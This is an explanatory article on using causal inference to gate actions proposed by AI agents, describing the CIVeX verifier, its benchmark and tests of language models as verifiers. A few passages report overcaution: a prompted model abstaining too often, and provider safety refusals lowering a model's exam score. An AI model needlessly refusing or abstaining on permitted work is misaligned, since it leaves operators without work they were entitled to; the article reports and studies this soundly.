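# Deciding whether an AI system's proposed action is safe when hidden confounders bias the data

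## How a hidden confounder misleads a gate

AI systems now propose actions such as restarting a server, moving money or adjusting a patient's dose. A gate is a check that decides, before execution, whether such an action goes ahead. It can be a few lines of code, a second AI model or a person with a checklist. To decide well, a gate needs an estimate of the action's effect, meaning the difference in outcome between imposing the action and imposing the alternative. This estimate usually has to come from logged data (also called observational data), which records actions that people or earlier systems chose for their own reasons, and what followed.

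A hidden confounder is an unrecorded factor that influenced both the choice of action and the result. It can make a comparison based on logged data differ from the action's actual effect, so that a harmful action looks helpful or a helpful one looks harmful. Collecting more records of the same kind does not correct the error.

The tools for dealing with hidden confounders come from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of interventions. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) note at the start of *Causal Inference* that causal conclusions require assumptions that an analysis of correlations does not. Someone has to supply those assumptions for a gate, and they are hard to check from the logs.

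### What the usual checks leave out

Developers already apply several checks to language agents (language models that can call external tools). A schema validator tests whether a tool call has the right format, a policy filter tests whether the agent has permission to make it, and a provenance tracker records where the inputs came from. *CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026), a preprint that proposes a causal gate for such agents, argues that a call can pass all of these checks and still make matters worse. For example, a command to restart a service may name a valid service, come from an agent with the necessary rights, and trace back to a genuine alert, but none of the checks tests whether restarting helps the service recover.

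Rovai's benchmark simulates six families of operations tasks, including service restarts. A gate that checked only the format of the call let every action through, so its rate of harmful executions equalled the share of harmful actions in the test, which was 50.3% of all cases under moderate confounding and 45.5% under strong confounding. Rovai built the tasks so that roughly half the actions would do harm, so these percentages don't indicate how often real agents propose harmful actions. They do show that a well-formed call carried no information about its effect. Checks on format, permission and provenance are still useful for stopping malformed or forbidden calls before anyone assesses their effects.

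### A service restart, worked through

Suppose an agent proposes restarting a service that has started to fail. The gate has logs of 1,000 earlier incidents in which engineers decided whether to restart. Half the incidents were mild and half severe, but the logs have no column for severity. The engineers could tell the difference, and they restarted in 80% of mild incidents and only 20% of severe ones, perhaps because they feared losing data when things looked bad. Restarting in fact does some harm at either level of severity, say because it drops working connections. The full picture, which nobody reading the logs has, looks like this:

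| Severity (unrecorded) | Engineers' choice | Incidents | Recoveries | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Restart | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| Mild | No restart | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Severe | Restart | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Severe | No restart | 400 | 120 | 30% |

Without the severity column, the four rows combine into two. Recovery followed 320 + 20 = 340 of the 500 restarts (68%), compared with 90 + 120 = 210 of the 500 incidents without a restart (42%). The recovery rate in the logs is therefore 26 percentage points higher for incidents with a restart.

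Write T = 1 for a restart, T = 0 for no restart, and Y = 1 for recovery. The 68% is the conditional probability P(Y=1 | T=1), the recovery rate among incidents in which engineers chose to restart. Of those incidents, 400 out of 500 were mild, so the calculation behind the figure is:

P(Y=1 | T=1) = 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%

P(Y=1 | T=0) = 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%

The gate needs a different quantity. If the agent restarts the service whenever it fails, the restarts will fall on mild and severe incidents alike, in the proportions in which incidents occur. The notation for this is do(). Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of their introductory textbook, explain P(Y=1 | do(T=1)) as the share of the whole population with Y = 1 if everyone in it had T fixed at 1. Conditioning on T = 1 narrows attention to certain cases and leaves the world as it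 was; do(T=1) changes the world. With half of all incidents mild and half severe:

P(Y=1 | do(T=1)) = 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%

P(Y=1 | do(T=0)) = 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%

Imposing a restart lowers the recovery rate by 10 points. The sign has flipped only because the two calculations weight mild and severe incidents differently. Both use the same recovery rates from the table.

If the engineers had left alone the 500 incidents they restarted, 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of them would have recovered. Restarting lowered that to 68%, a loss of 10 points. The incidents they did leave alone recovered 42% of the time, so even without restarts, the restarted group would have had a recovery rate 78 − 42 = 36 points higher. Subtracting the 10 points of harm from this gives the misleading 26-point difference in the logs.

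The example is invented, but Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, measured a similar gap in a setting where they could both observe and intervene. They trained an AI agent in a small simulated maze with a reward pill at the end of either the left or the right arm. During training, the floor was always sand when the pill was on the left and always grass when it was on the right. When they observed the trained agent under the same conditions, it went left 99.6% of the time if the pill was on the left, which suggests that the pill guides it. When they instead placed the pill at random, regardless of the floor, the figure dropped to 53.6%, close to chance, because the agent had been following the floor. A second agent, trained on all four combinations of floor and pill, scored 99.6% in both tests, so the researchers could not have told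 the two agents apart in the left-hand case by observation alone. Operators of a live service can rarely measure both quantities for the same system, as researchers can in a toy maze.

### The same problem as a graph

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. The graph for the restart case, with severity S included, has three arrows. One runs from S to T because engineers took severity into account. Another runs from S to Y because severe incidents recover less often. The third runs from T to Y and represents any effect of the restart itself.

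Since the logs lack S, the usual convention is to drop it from the drawing and join T and Y with a double-headed edge (also called a bidirected edge), the mark for a hidden common cause. What remains is two variables with two links between them:

T → Y (restarting influences recovery)

T ↔ Y (something unrecorded influences both)

In *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, Pearl (1995) calls this shape a bow pattern and points out that the substantive claims in such diagrams lie in the missing links. An analyst who leaves out the double-headed edge T ↔ Y is claiming that no unrecorded factor influenced both the engineers and the outcome. Any table of restarts and recoveries fits the graph with or without that edge, so the analyst has to base the claim on knowledge of how the engineers worked. If the analyst is wrong to omit the edge, the gate will treat the +26 points it computes as the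 effect.

A structural causal model adds to the graph the equations and chance factors that generate each variable. In the restart case, the first rule sets the severity by a coin toss. Under the second, the engineers restart with probability 0.8 if the incident is mild and 0.2 if it is severe. The third determines recovery from the severity and the engineers' choice. Pearl defines an intervention as an edit to these rules. To impose a restart, we replace the rule for the engineers' choice with T = 1 and leave the other rules unchanged. In the graph, this removes every arrowhead pointing into T, including the one on the double-headed edge. Any difference in recovery between do(T=1) and do(T=0) must then come through T → Y.

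The edit tacitly assumes that an imposed action is otherwise the same as a chosen one, as Pearl, Glymour and Jewell point out. This assumption may not hold when an AI agent takes over from people. An engineer might move traffic off a machine before restarting it. An agent that only issues the restart command is taking a different action, and records of the engineers' restarts would be a poor guide to its effects even if the logs included severity.

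### When logged data are enough

An effect is identifiable if, given the causal graph, an analyst can compute it from logged data alone. Pearl's formal definition requires that any two models with the same graph and the same distribution of recorded variables give the same effect. In the bow pattern, two such models can give different effects, because an analyst can attribute any portion of the association to the hidden factor (the case of search advertising at eBay includes the proof). The logs may still yield bounds, a lowest and a highest possible effect, and the case of the cholesterol drug trial shows how to calculate them.

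Now suppose that the engineers had written down the severity of each incident. That makes back-door adjustment possible: comparing like with like on recorded variables that block every non-causal path between action and outcome. A back-door path is one that enters the action through an arrow pointing at it, as T ← S → Y does. The adjustment formula for a restart is:

P(Y=1 | do(T=1)) = P(Y=1 | T=1, mild) × P(mild) + P(Y=1 | T=1, severe) × P(severe)

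This is the sum that gave 50% above, but every term can now be calculated from the logs. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell derive the formula from two things that stay the same when someone imposes the action. The first is the mix of mild and severe incidents, because restarting a service does not change how the incident began. The second is the way recovery depends on severity and restarting. Their example is a record of 700 patients in which gender influenced both who took a drug and who recovered. The drug appears harmful in the pooled figures, but adjusting for gender gives a recovery rate of 83.2% if everyone takes the drug and 78.2% if nobody does.

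Adjusting for more columns can make the answer worse. Pearl's back-door criterion requires that the set of adjustment variables contain nothing that the action influences and that it block every path between action and outcome that has an arrow into the action. The error rate one minute after a restart fails the first requirement, because adjusting for it would remove part of the effect that the gate is meant to measure. A path on which two arrows point into the same variable carries no association unless the gate adjusts for that variable.

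A confounder can sometimes be corrected for even if it is not in the logs. If the engineers had decided purely by the colour of a dashboard light, and the logs held the colour, then adjusting for colour would block the path from restart back through colour to severity and on to recovery. This matters for gates because earlier automated systems made many of the logged choices. Where a program chose the action and the log holds every input it used, adjusting for those inputs leaves no hidden confounding between the action and the outcome. Human choices are harder to adjust for, because an experienced engineer also responds to things the logs don't record, such as a colleague's tone of voice or a graph that looks odd.

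Adjustment can fail when a program chooses the actions, though, because it needs overlap: within each group that the analyst compares, some cases must have received the action and some not. Rovai lists this among the assumptions of CIVeX under the name positivity. If a program always restarts on the same inputs, there are no cases without a restart to compare. Likewise, if the engineers had never restarted during a severe incident, a severity column would not help, because the records would not show how often severe incidents recovered after a restart. Déletang and colleagues faced this problem in their maze, where a pill on the left never occurred with grass underfoot until they arranged it.

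When no recorded variables block the back-door paths, front-door adjustment can sometimes identify the action's effect by using a recorded intermediate variable. This variable must carry all of the action's influence on the outcome and have no hidden common cause with either the action or the outcome. Tar deposits might meet these conditions for the effect of smoking on lung cancer. The analyst estimates the effect of the action on the intermediate variable, then the effect of the intermediate variable on the outcome while adjusting for the action, and chains the two estimates together.

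Back-door and front-door adjustment both follow from the do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do() as expressions that do not. In 1995 Pearl left open whether the rules are enough to derive every identifiable effect, and *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2012) proves that they are. This matters for a gate because, if the rules cannot remove the do() for a given graph, no other analysis of the same logs can identify the effect without assumptions that the graph does not contain, such as that all the relationships are linear.

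### Why more logs do not help

A logged comparison can differ from the true effect because of sampling error and confounding bias. Sampling error arises because the logs hold a finite number of incidents, and it roughly halves when the number of incidents quadruples. Confounding bias arises because the engineers restarted a different mix of incidents from the mix they left alone. Logging another million incidents handled in the same way would not change that difference, so the 36-point head start would remain.

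A common safeguard against chance is a lower confidence bound, a value that the estimated effect exceeds with a stated confidence, allowing for sampling error only. Suppose the gate executes an action whenever the 95% lower bound on the logged difference is above zero, and suppose the recovery rates in the logs sit at 68% and 42%, with restarts in half of the incidents. The standard formula for a difference between two proportions then gives:

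| Logged incidents | Logged difference | 95% lower confidence bound | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +26 points | +10 points | −10 points |
| 1,000 | +26 points | +21 points | −10 points |
| 100,000 | +26 points | +25.5 points | −10 points |

The gate approves the restart in every row. More data raise the lower bound towards 26, further from the true value, so if a cautious operator waits for more logs, the wrong action will look better supported.

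Pearl opens his 1995 paper with a similar problem from farming. Researchers want to know whether fumigating soil raises oat yields. The farmers insist on choosing which plots to fumigate, and their choice depends on last year's population of eelworms, a pest that nobody counted at the time. Pearl writes that this biases the estimated effect "regardless of sample size". He proposes collecting different measurements, by analysing soil samples for eelworms before and after treatment.

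A better predictive model does not solve the problem. Suppose a team trains a neural network on the incident logs to predict recovery from the restart decision. With enough data, its predictions will settle at 68% and 42%, which are correct as long as the engineers make the decisions. They become wrong when an agent without access to severity takes over, because a restart then no longer indicates that an experienced person judged the incident to be mild. High accuracy on held-out logs is therefore not evidence that the model predicts the effect of the agent's own actions.

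### Two errors and four choices

A gate can fail by carrying out an action whose true effect is harmful (false execution) or by refusing one whose true effect is beneficial (missed opportunity).

A gate that relies on the restart logs makes false executions. Over the next 1,000 incidents, restarting every time would lead to about 500 recoveries, compared with 600 if every incident were left alone. The engineers, who restarted in some incidents and not in others, had 550.

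Hidden confounding can just as easily make a helpful action look harmful. Suppose instead that a restart raises recovery from 80% to 90% in mild incidents and from 20% to 30% in severe ones, and that engineers restart in only 20% of mild incidents but 80% of severe ones. The logs would then show 42% recovery after restarts and 68% without them. Restarting would appear to lower recovery by 26 points when it actually raises it by 10, so a gate that relies on these logs would refuse a helpful action.

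The operator has to decide how to weigh the two errors against each other. Rovai's scoring subtracts the full size of the effect for executing a harmful action and 0.3 times that size for refusing a beneficial one. A correct decision of either kind adds the full size, minus a small penalty for acting. A false execution therefore scores lower than the correct decision by about twice the size of the effect, and a missed opportunity by about 1.3 times. Rovai acknowledges that these weights are a choice. A hospital would presumably set them differently from a team that manages a web cache. Missed opportunities need some penalty, though, because a gate that refuses every action never executes a harmful one, but it is also useless.

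A gate that can only say yes or no has to pick one of these errors to risk whenever the logs cannot settle the effect. Rovai gives the gate four choices:

- Execute, when the effect is identifiable and its lower confidence bound clears a set threshold.
- Reject, when the effect is identifiable but the bound falls short, or when the action costs too much.
- Experiment, when the effect is not identifiable and the action is cheap and reversible enough to try out.
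- Abstain, when the effect is not identifiable and trying the action out would be too costly or could not be undone.

Rejecting and abstaining both leave the action undone, but they call for different follow-up. A gate rejects an action based on an estimate of its effect and abstains when no such estimate exists, so an abstention could be revisited if the logs gain a new column or a safer way of testing becomes available.

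For the service restart, the graph contains T ↔ Y and the logs have no severity column, so the gate can justify neither executing nor rejecting the action. Restarts take little effort and the service comes back up afterwards, so the sensible choice is a randomised experiment, in which chance decides which incidents receive the restart. Randomisation divides mild and severe incidents about evenly between the two groups, so the expected recovery rates are those from the do() calculation, 50% with a restart and 60% without. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, about 385 incidents in each group give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the 5% significance level. The experiment would lose about 38 recoveries among the restarted incidents, compared with leaving them all alone. No comparable trial is possible when the proposed action is deleting a customer database,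 so a gate that cannot identify the effect has to abstain.

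## CIVeX: a causal gate for language agents that use tools

CIVeX, short for Causal Intervention Verifier, is a program that sits between a language agent and its tools. For each action the agent proposes, CIVeX returns one of the four verdicts described above: execute, reject, experiment or abstain. Rovai presented it in May 2026, along with a benchmark for testing such gates.

CIVeX checks whether a proposed action's effect can be determined from the logs, assuming that a causal graph drawn in advance by a developer is correct. It does not suggest actions or learn the graph from data. Because an algorithm makes the check, the same graph and logs always produce the same verdict, and an auditor can rerun the decision later. However, the check cannot detect errors in the graph, and the gate's safety depends most on the graph.

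### From a tool call to a verdict

Rovai's worked example is an agent that proposes adding an index to a database table. An index is a lookup structure that speeds up searches but slows down changes to the table, because the database has to update the index each time. Adding one can therefore help or hurt, depending on how people use the table.

CIVeX needs the proposal in a fixed format called an action frame. The frame lists the tool (add_index), the variable the action would change (whether the table has the index) and the value to give it (yes). It also lists the utility variable, the outcome used to judge the action, which here is milliseconds of delay saved. The last two entries are the expected cost in the same units (0.05) and whether the action is reversible.

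The frame defines a causal query. Write T = 1 for adding the index, T = 0 for leaving the table alone and Y for the delay saved. The gate has to estimate the effect

θ = E[Y | do(T=1)] − E[Y | do(T=0)]

where E[ ] stands for an average. For the service restart, the same calculation gave −10 points.

CIVeX uses the committed graph, the causal graph that the developer fixed beforehand, to check whether θ can be determined from the logs. In the example, the logs record the number of searches and the number of writes on each table. Both variables have arrows into T and Y, and T has an arrow into Y. The graph has no double-headed edge, so the developer is assuming that there is no hidden confounder. A developer who is unsure can commit several candidate graphs, although the tests used one graph at a time.

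Four rules turn the frame, the graph and the logs into a verdict:

1. CIVeX executes calls that only read or compute something. It rejects malformed calls and forbidden kinds of action.
2. It searches each candidate graph for a back-door or front-door adjustment that would identify the effect.
3. If every candidate graph identifies the effect, CIVeX estimates the lower confidence bound under each graph and keeps the lowest. It then executes or rejects the action, depending on this bound and the cost.
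4. If any candidate graph leaves the effect unidentified, CIVeX calls for an experiment or abstains, depending on the action's cost and reversibility.

For the index, adjusting for searches and writes blocks both back-door paths, so the effect is identifiable. CIVeX then fits a linear regression of the delay saved on the index, searches and writes. The coefficient on the index is the estimated effect, +3.10 milliseconds, and its lower confidence bound is +2.85. The bound is above its threshold of zero and the cost is within its limit of 0.5, so the verdict is execute. For a one-sided 95% bound, the gap between the estimate and the bound is 1.645 standard errors, so the standard error is about 0.15 milliseconds.

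Along with this verdict, CIVeX issues a causal certificate that records the grounds for it:

| Part of the certificate | Entry for the index |
|---|---|
| Committed graph | Searches and writes influence both T and Y; no double-headed edge |
| Assumptions | A correct graph, overlap and the others that the safety bound needs |
| Identification argument | Back-door adjustment for searches and writes |
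| Estimated effect | +3.10 |
| Lower confidence bound | +2.85 |
| Provenance | A hash of the logs (a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data) |
| Risk | 0.05 |

Rovai defines the risk entry as an upper bound on potential harm, but the figure in the example matches the action's expected cost. The rules only compare that cost with the limit and include no estimate of how badly the action could turn out.

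Now suppose the developer suspects that engineers tended to add indexes shortly before moving a table to faster disks, and that no log mentions the moves. The developer adds a double-headed edge, T ↔ Y, to the graph. The regression on the same logs would still give +3.10, but no recorded variable blocks the new path, so CIVeX does not use the estimate. Because an administrator can remove an index and the cost is low, the verdict changes from execute to experiment. For an irreversible or expensive action, it would change to abstain. After a randomised experiment, CIVeX drops the double-headed edge and applies the third rule to the trial data.

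### Two propositions about false executions

Rovai's first proposition covers a gate that executes any action whose logged difference is positive. An action is a trap if it is harmful but has a positive logged difference, like the restart that lowered recovery while appearing to raise it. The gate's false-execution rate is at least the share of traps among the proposals, and its expected loss over H proposals is at least H × the share of traps × the average harm of a trap.

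The first part is true almost by definition. Such a gate executes every trap, and every false execution it makes is a trap, so the two rates are in fact equal. The second part matters more in practice. More logs do not shrink the bias, so the loss keeps growing in proportion to the number of proposals. The proposition does not establish how common traps are in real operations. It also does not cover beneficial actions that look harmful in the logs, because those lead to missed opportunities rather than false executions.

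The second proposition is about CIVeX itself. If the threshold is zero and the lower bound has confidence 1 − α, then

P(execute and θ < 0) ≤ α

CIVeX executes an action only if the lower bound on its effect is zero or higher. A harmful action has a true effect below zero, so if CIVeX executes one, the bound must be above the true effect. A 95% lower bound exceeds the true effect at most 5% of the time.

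This argument needs four assumptions:

- The committed graph is correct.
- The logs have overlap in every group that the gate compares.
- The estimate settles on the true effect as data accumulate, and the lower bound has its stated coverage.
- Taking the action in one case does not change the outcome in another.

The last of these could fail for an index that frees up capacity for neighbouring tables. If the developer commits several graphs, the 5% bound still holds as long as the true graph is among them, because CIVeX executes an action only if the bound computed under each graph clears the threshold.

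The proposition limits the joint probability, across all proposals, that CIVeX executes an action and that the action is harmful. Operators will more often want to know what share of the executed actions are harmful, which can be much larger. With α at 5%, an average of up to 50 harmful executions per 1,000 proposals would satisfy the bound. If the gate executes only 100 of those proposals, half of its executions could be harmful.

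This could happen if most proposals did very slight harm. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 have an effect just below zero and the other 50 are clearly beneficial. Sampling error pushes the lower bound above zero for about 5% of the 950, or roughly 48 actions. The gate executes these along with the 50 beneficial ones, so nearly half of its executions are harmful even though the 5% error bound holds. In general, the harmful share of executions can be as high as α divided by the share of proposals that the gate executes.

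The proof supports only the joint version, which Rovai states in the theory section, adding that it does not bound the harmful share of executions. In the abstract, however, Rovai writes that CIVeX's "per-execute false-execution probability" stays below the limit, and similar wording appears in the list of limitations and an appendix.

An agent can also weaken the guarantee by how it picks its proposals. If it uses the logs to compare a hundred possible actions and proposes the one that looks best, the estimate for that action is probably too high, and the 5% figure no longer applies to it.

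### Results on Causal-ToolBench

Scoring a gate requires knowing the true effect of every action, which logs from a live system rarely show. Rovai therefore built a benchmark, Causal-ToolBench, from simulated workflows. It has 1,890 instances from six families of operations tasks: database indexes, service restarts, migrations, caches, log retention and branches of code. All actions in a family share a name, but about half of them are harmful, so a gate cannot succeed by learning which names are safe. The instances come from seven random seeds, the starting numbers that determine a simulation's chance draws.

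Each instance is a structural causal model with one rule for the choice of action and one for the outcome:

P(T=1) = sigmoid(γ₁U₁ + γ₂U₂ + …)

Y = β₀ + θT + β₁U₁ + β₂U₂ + … + noise

The U variables are confounders, some recorded and some possibly hidden, scaled so that one unit is one standard deviation. The sigmoid function converts any number into a probability. Each γ measures how strongly a confounder affects the choice of action, and each β how strongly it affects the outcome.

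In the moderate regime (1,050 instances), the hidden confounder's γ and β have magnitudes of at most 0.6. In the adversarial regime (840 instances), both have a magnitude of 2.5, so an increase of one standard deviation in the confounder multiplies the odds of the action by about 12, compared with at most 1.8 in the moderate regime. Rovai also chose the signs so that the confounding is always misleading. The confounder makes both the action and good outcomes more likely when the action is harmful, but when the action is beneficial, whatever makes it more likely also makes bad outcomes more likely.

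Every gate received the same action frame, logs and graph. If CIVeX called for an experiment and the instance allowed one, the benchmark supplied a second dataset from the same simulation, with T assigned at random. The main results were:

| Gate | False executions, moderate | Mean score, moderate | False executions, adversarial | Mean score, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle that knows the true effect | 0.0% | +2.90 | 0.0% | +2.76 |
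| Gate that trusts the logs | 0.0% | +2.90 | 28.3% | −0.27 |
| CIVeX | 0.0% | +2.29 | 0.0% | +2.23 |
| CIVeX without experiments | 0.0% | +2.04 | 0.0% | +0.99 |
| Always abstain | 0.0% | +1.43 | 0.0% | +0.99 |

Always abstaining earns a positive score because the scoring rule credits a correct refusal with the full size of the harm avoided.

Under moderate confounding, the gate that treated the logs as unbiased matched the oracle and outperformed CIVeX. The hidden confounder was too weak to reverse the sign of any effect that mattered, so caution only made CIVeX miss beneficial actions. It correctly executed the action in 29.6% of all instances, compared with 49.7% for the oracle, so it missed about two in five beneficial actions.

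Under adversarial confounding, the gate that relied on the logs performed worse than refusing every action. CIVeX made no false executions. It erred on 15.1% of the instances, and all of these errors were missed opportunities.

CIVeX's advantage in the adversarial regime came entirely from the experiments. Without them it executed nothing, and its score fell to +0.99, the same as that of a gate that always abstains. CIVeX used the graph to establish that the logs were not enough to determine the effect, and the benchmark then supplied a flawless trial. The eBay case explains why an experiment is necessary in that situation. Real trials take time, and some of the people or systems in them receive the worse option, as in the trial of restarts. Rovai's scoring rule does not count harm done during a trial, and Rovai describes the trials as idealised.

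A further test varied the strength of the hidden confounder, using new simulations:

| Size of the hidden confounder's γ and β | False executions, gate that trusts the logs | Mean score, gate that trusts the logs | Mean score, CIVeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0% | +2.75 | +2.24 |
| 1.5 | 0.2% | +2.65 | +2.24 |
| 2.0 | 5.1% | +1.92 | +2.24 |
| 2.5 | 30.5% | −0.42 | +2.24 |
| 3.0 | 44.1% | −1.68 | +2.24 |
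| 4.0 | 45.6% | −1.80 | +2.24 |

The sudden drop between 2.0 and 3.0 occurs because the logged difference has the wrong sign once the confounding bias exceeds the action's true effect. The true effects average about 2.8 in size. If the hidden confounder follows a normal distribution, the two equations above imply a bias of about 2.4 at strength 2.0, 3.3 at 2.5 and 4.1 at 3.0. CIVeX's score stays the same throughout because its executions rely on the randomised data.

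The choice between CIVeX and a simpler gate depends on how strong the hidden confounding is, which an operator cannot determine from the logs. In this benchmark, the simpler gate performed better at confounding strengths up to 1.5. Sensitivity analysis, discussed in the hormone therapy case, estimates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn a result.

The absence of false executions in 1,890 instances is weaker evidence than it might seem. A common rule of thumb puts the upper 95% limit on the event rate at 3/n after zero events in n independent trials, which gives 0.16% here. But instances from the same seed are not fully independent. With the seven seeds as the unit, the limit is 3/7, or 43%, and Rovai recommends this figure for generalising. The benchmark is also a weak test of the 5% bound. If the standard error in the index example is typical, an average effect of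 2.8 is more than 18 standard errors from zero, so sampling error alone would almost never make a harmful action look beneficial.

CIVeX lacks a useful comparison with an obvious rival, a gate that applies a lower confidence bound to the raw logged difference, with no graph. Rovai included such a gate, but it executed nothing in either regime, which Rovai attributes to instability in small samples. The comparison with log-based decisions therefore depends on the other gate, which approves an action when the logged association passes a confidence check.

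Rovai is the preprint's only author and designed the gate, the benchmark and the scoring rule. To test how much the ranking depends on the scoring rule, Rovai tried 20 combinations of penalties for missing opportunities and for acting. In all 20, CIVeX scored higher than always abstaining, and under adversarial confounding it also scored higher than the gate that relies on the logs. But the data come from simulations designed to make the logs misleading.

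### Language models in place of the algorithm

A developer might prefer to ask a capable language model for the verdict. Rovai tested this in the May 2026 preprint with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both received the committed graph and a summary of the logs, including the average outcome with and without the action and the adjusted estimate with its 95% interval. The prompt contained the criteria for each verdict, two worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. In a simpler version, Opus had to answer in one word.

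| Verifier | False executions, moderate | Mean score, moderate | False executions, adversarial | Correct executions, adversarial | Mean score, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIVeX | 0.0% | +2.29 | 0.0% | 39.4% | +2.23 |
| Opus 4.7, step by step | 0.2% | +2.28 | 0.0% | 20.0% | +1.65 |
| Sonnet 4.6, step by step | 2.3% | +2.08 | 1.0% | 28.0% | +1.82 |
| Opus 4.7, one word | 5.7% | +1.87 | 10.2% | 39.4% | +1.57 |

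Opus with step-by-step reasoning nearly matched CIVeX under moderate confounding. Under adversarial confounding it was safe but too cautious, with about half as many correct executions as CIVeX. The prompt may partly explain this, because it included a warning about heavy penalties for false executions and the advice "When in doubt, abstain". Sonnet executed more of the good actions than Opus, but also some harmful ones. The adversarial results for both step-by-step versions cover only five of the seven seeds because the budget for model calls ran out.

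The experiment covers one prompt design and two models from one company, so other prompts or models could do better. Still, the algorithm applies the rule about the lower bound every time, while a language model applies it only when it reasons correctly about the case. A better prompt or model makes correct reasoning more frequent but doesn't guarantee it for any single action.

Research on a related task also favours algorithmic checks. Developers often have a language model attempt a question several times, then choose among the answers. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing on 1,111 sets of answers to causal questions. Its program, CALVER, checks each answer against the rules of causal graphs, for example by testing whether a proposed set of variables blocks every back-door path. CALVER picked a valid answer 42.1% of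 the time. A language model acting as judge, given the same graph and question, scored 14.8 percentage points lower. A much larger judge, with 72 billion parameters, did about as well as picking the most frequent answer. A check on format alone picked a valid answer only 23.5% of the time, which fits Rovai's finding that a well-formed tool call carries no information about its effect.

The answers in that study came from fairly small open models. In this part of the study, Vaidya and colleagues also graded answers by the same graph rules that CALVER applies, which favors CALVER. But they got a similar result with DoVerifier, a checker that another team had built. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced DoVerifier, which tests whether a causal formula written by a language model follows from a given graph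 by the do-calculus and the rules of probability. Choosing the first answer that DoVerifier could prove raised accuracy on 240 questions from 49.6% to 80.0%.

Newer and larger models do better at recognising when the logs cannot answer a causal question, but they still make mistakes. Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026), in *CausalDS*, gave twelve AI agents simulated data together with a story that described how the variables influence one another. The agents could write and run code. For questions that the graph does not identify, the correct answer was to abstain. On questions with a single right answer, including those where that answer was to abstain, the pass rates on two exams were:

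| Model | Realistic exam | Hard exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 90.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 65.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 85.4% |

The provider's safety refusals lowered Fable's score on the realistic exam. Both exams also had few questions of this type, about 35 on the realistic one and about 100 on the hard one, although each model took both three times.

All twelve agents worked out the graph from the story almost perfectly. Their most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect was identifiable when the graph did not support that claim. This usually happened when the data included an instrument, a variable that influences the action and affects the outcome only through the action. In one scene, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, while an unrecorded property of the soil influences both irrigation and erosion. The subsidy provides some information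 about the effect of irrigation on erosion, but it does not identify the average effect without further assumptions. Some models answered nearly every identifiable question correctly but abstained on only about half of the unidentifiable ones.

With an error of this kind, a gate would approve an action based on a biased estimate. The agents' 95% intervals also contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. Leban and colleagues found that in three quarters of the misses, the interval was in the right place but too narrow. A gate that took its lower bound from such an interval would set the bound too high. The agents in CausalDS did not have to approve or refuse actions, so its pass rates are not false-execution rates.

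### Checks on data from other sources

Rovai also ran CIVeX on three datasets from outside the benchmark. The largest, IHDP, combines the characteristics of infants from a US randomised trial, the Infant Health and Development Program, with simulated outcomes, so the true effect of treatment on each infant is known. Treatment was harmful in 487 of the 7,470 cases. CIVeX treated 10 of these, a false-execution rate of 0.13% of all cases, compared with 6.5% for treating everyone. It correctly treated 93.4% of all cases, just below the oracle's 93.5%.

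These good results show that CIVeX can adjust for recorded variables and allow for sampling error. They don't test how it handles hidden confounders, because the committed graph for IHDP lists all 25 recorded characteristics as confounders and includes no hidden ones. When CIVeX requested an experiment, the test looked up the true effect. Without these lookups, the false-execution rate was the same, but correct executions fell to 88.3%.

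The second dataset comes from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese online shop that released logs of its product recommendations. An algorithm that learns from clicks chose some of the recommendations, and chance chose others. Rovai used the random ones to establish the truth and called an item safe if its click rate there was above average. The results for 48 items were:

| Method | False executions, share of items | False executions, share of executions | Correct decisions |
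|---|---|---|---|
| CIVeX | 0.00% | 0.00% | 56.2% |
| Following the sign in the algorithm's logs | 16.67% | 50.00% | 56.2% |

CIVeX appears to have avoided false executions here by recommending no actions at all, so this result probably doesn't confirm, as Rovai says it does, that the absence of false executions carries over to real production logs. The simpler method made 8 false executions (16.67% of 48), which were half of its 16 executions, so the other 8 were correct. It made 27 correct decisions in all (56.2% of 48), so 19 were correct refusals, and the number of unsafe items was 8 + 19 = 27. CIVeX also made 27 correct decisions. Since it made no false executions, it must have refused all 27 unsafe items, which leaves no correct executions. A gate that always abstains would have had the same score.

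The third check used a randomised trial of a US employment programme, in which participants earned $1,794 more on average than the control group. CIVeX's adjusted estimate was $1,676, with a lower bound of $626, so it would have approved the programme. Random assignment had already removed the confounding from these data, so none of the three datasets shows whether CIVeX can protect against a hidden confounder outside a simulation.

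### A graph taken on trust

The safety proposition assumes a correct graph, and Rovai calls the committed graph the "trusted computing base", a computer security term for the parts of a system that all its protections rely on. One test in the May preprint made the graph overly cautious by marking recorded confounders as hidden. CIVeX still made no false executions, but its correct executions fell from 32.4% to 17.9% once half or more of the confounders were marked this way. A follow-up that September, *Who Verifies the Graph?* (Rovai, 2026), showed that a wrong graph can lead CIVeX to execute harmful actions with valid certificates. In its tests, checks against randomised data caught all the harmful executions generated.

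CALVER has the same dependence. Vaidya and colleagues prove that a strict version of its certificate correctly determines whether an effect exceeds a threshold, but only if the graph and data distribution it is given are correct. They also point out that the graph's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to whether the decision is right. A single error about a confounder can reverse the decision even if almost every other edge is correct, while an error in a part of the graph irrelevant to the action may have no effect.

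Rovai outlines how to obtain and maintain the causal graph but does not test the process. Experts would propose a graph, drawing on earlier trials where these exist. Developers would compare its predictions with held-out experimental data, store each version in a signed registry and monitor the logs for changes that call for a new review. This would be a lot of upkeep for a team with hundreds of tools, since each may need its own graph.

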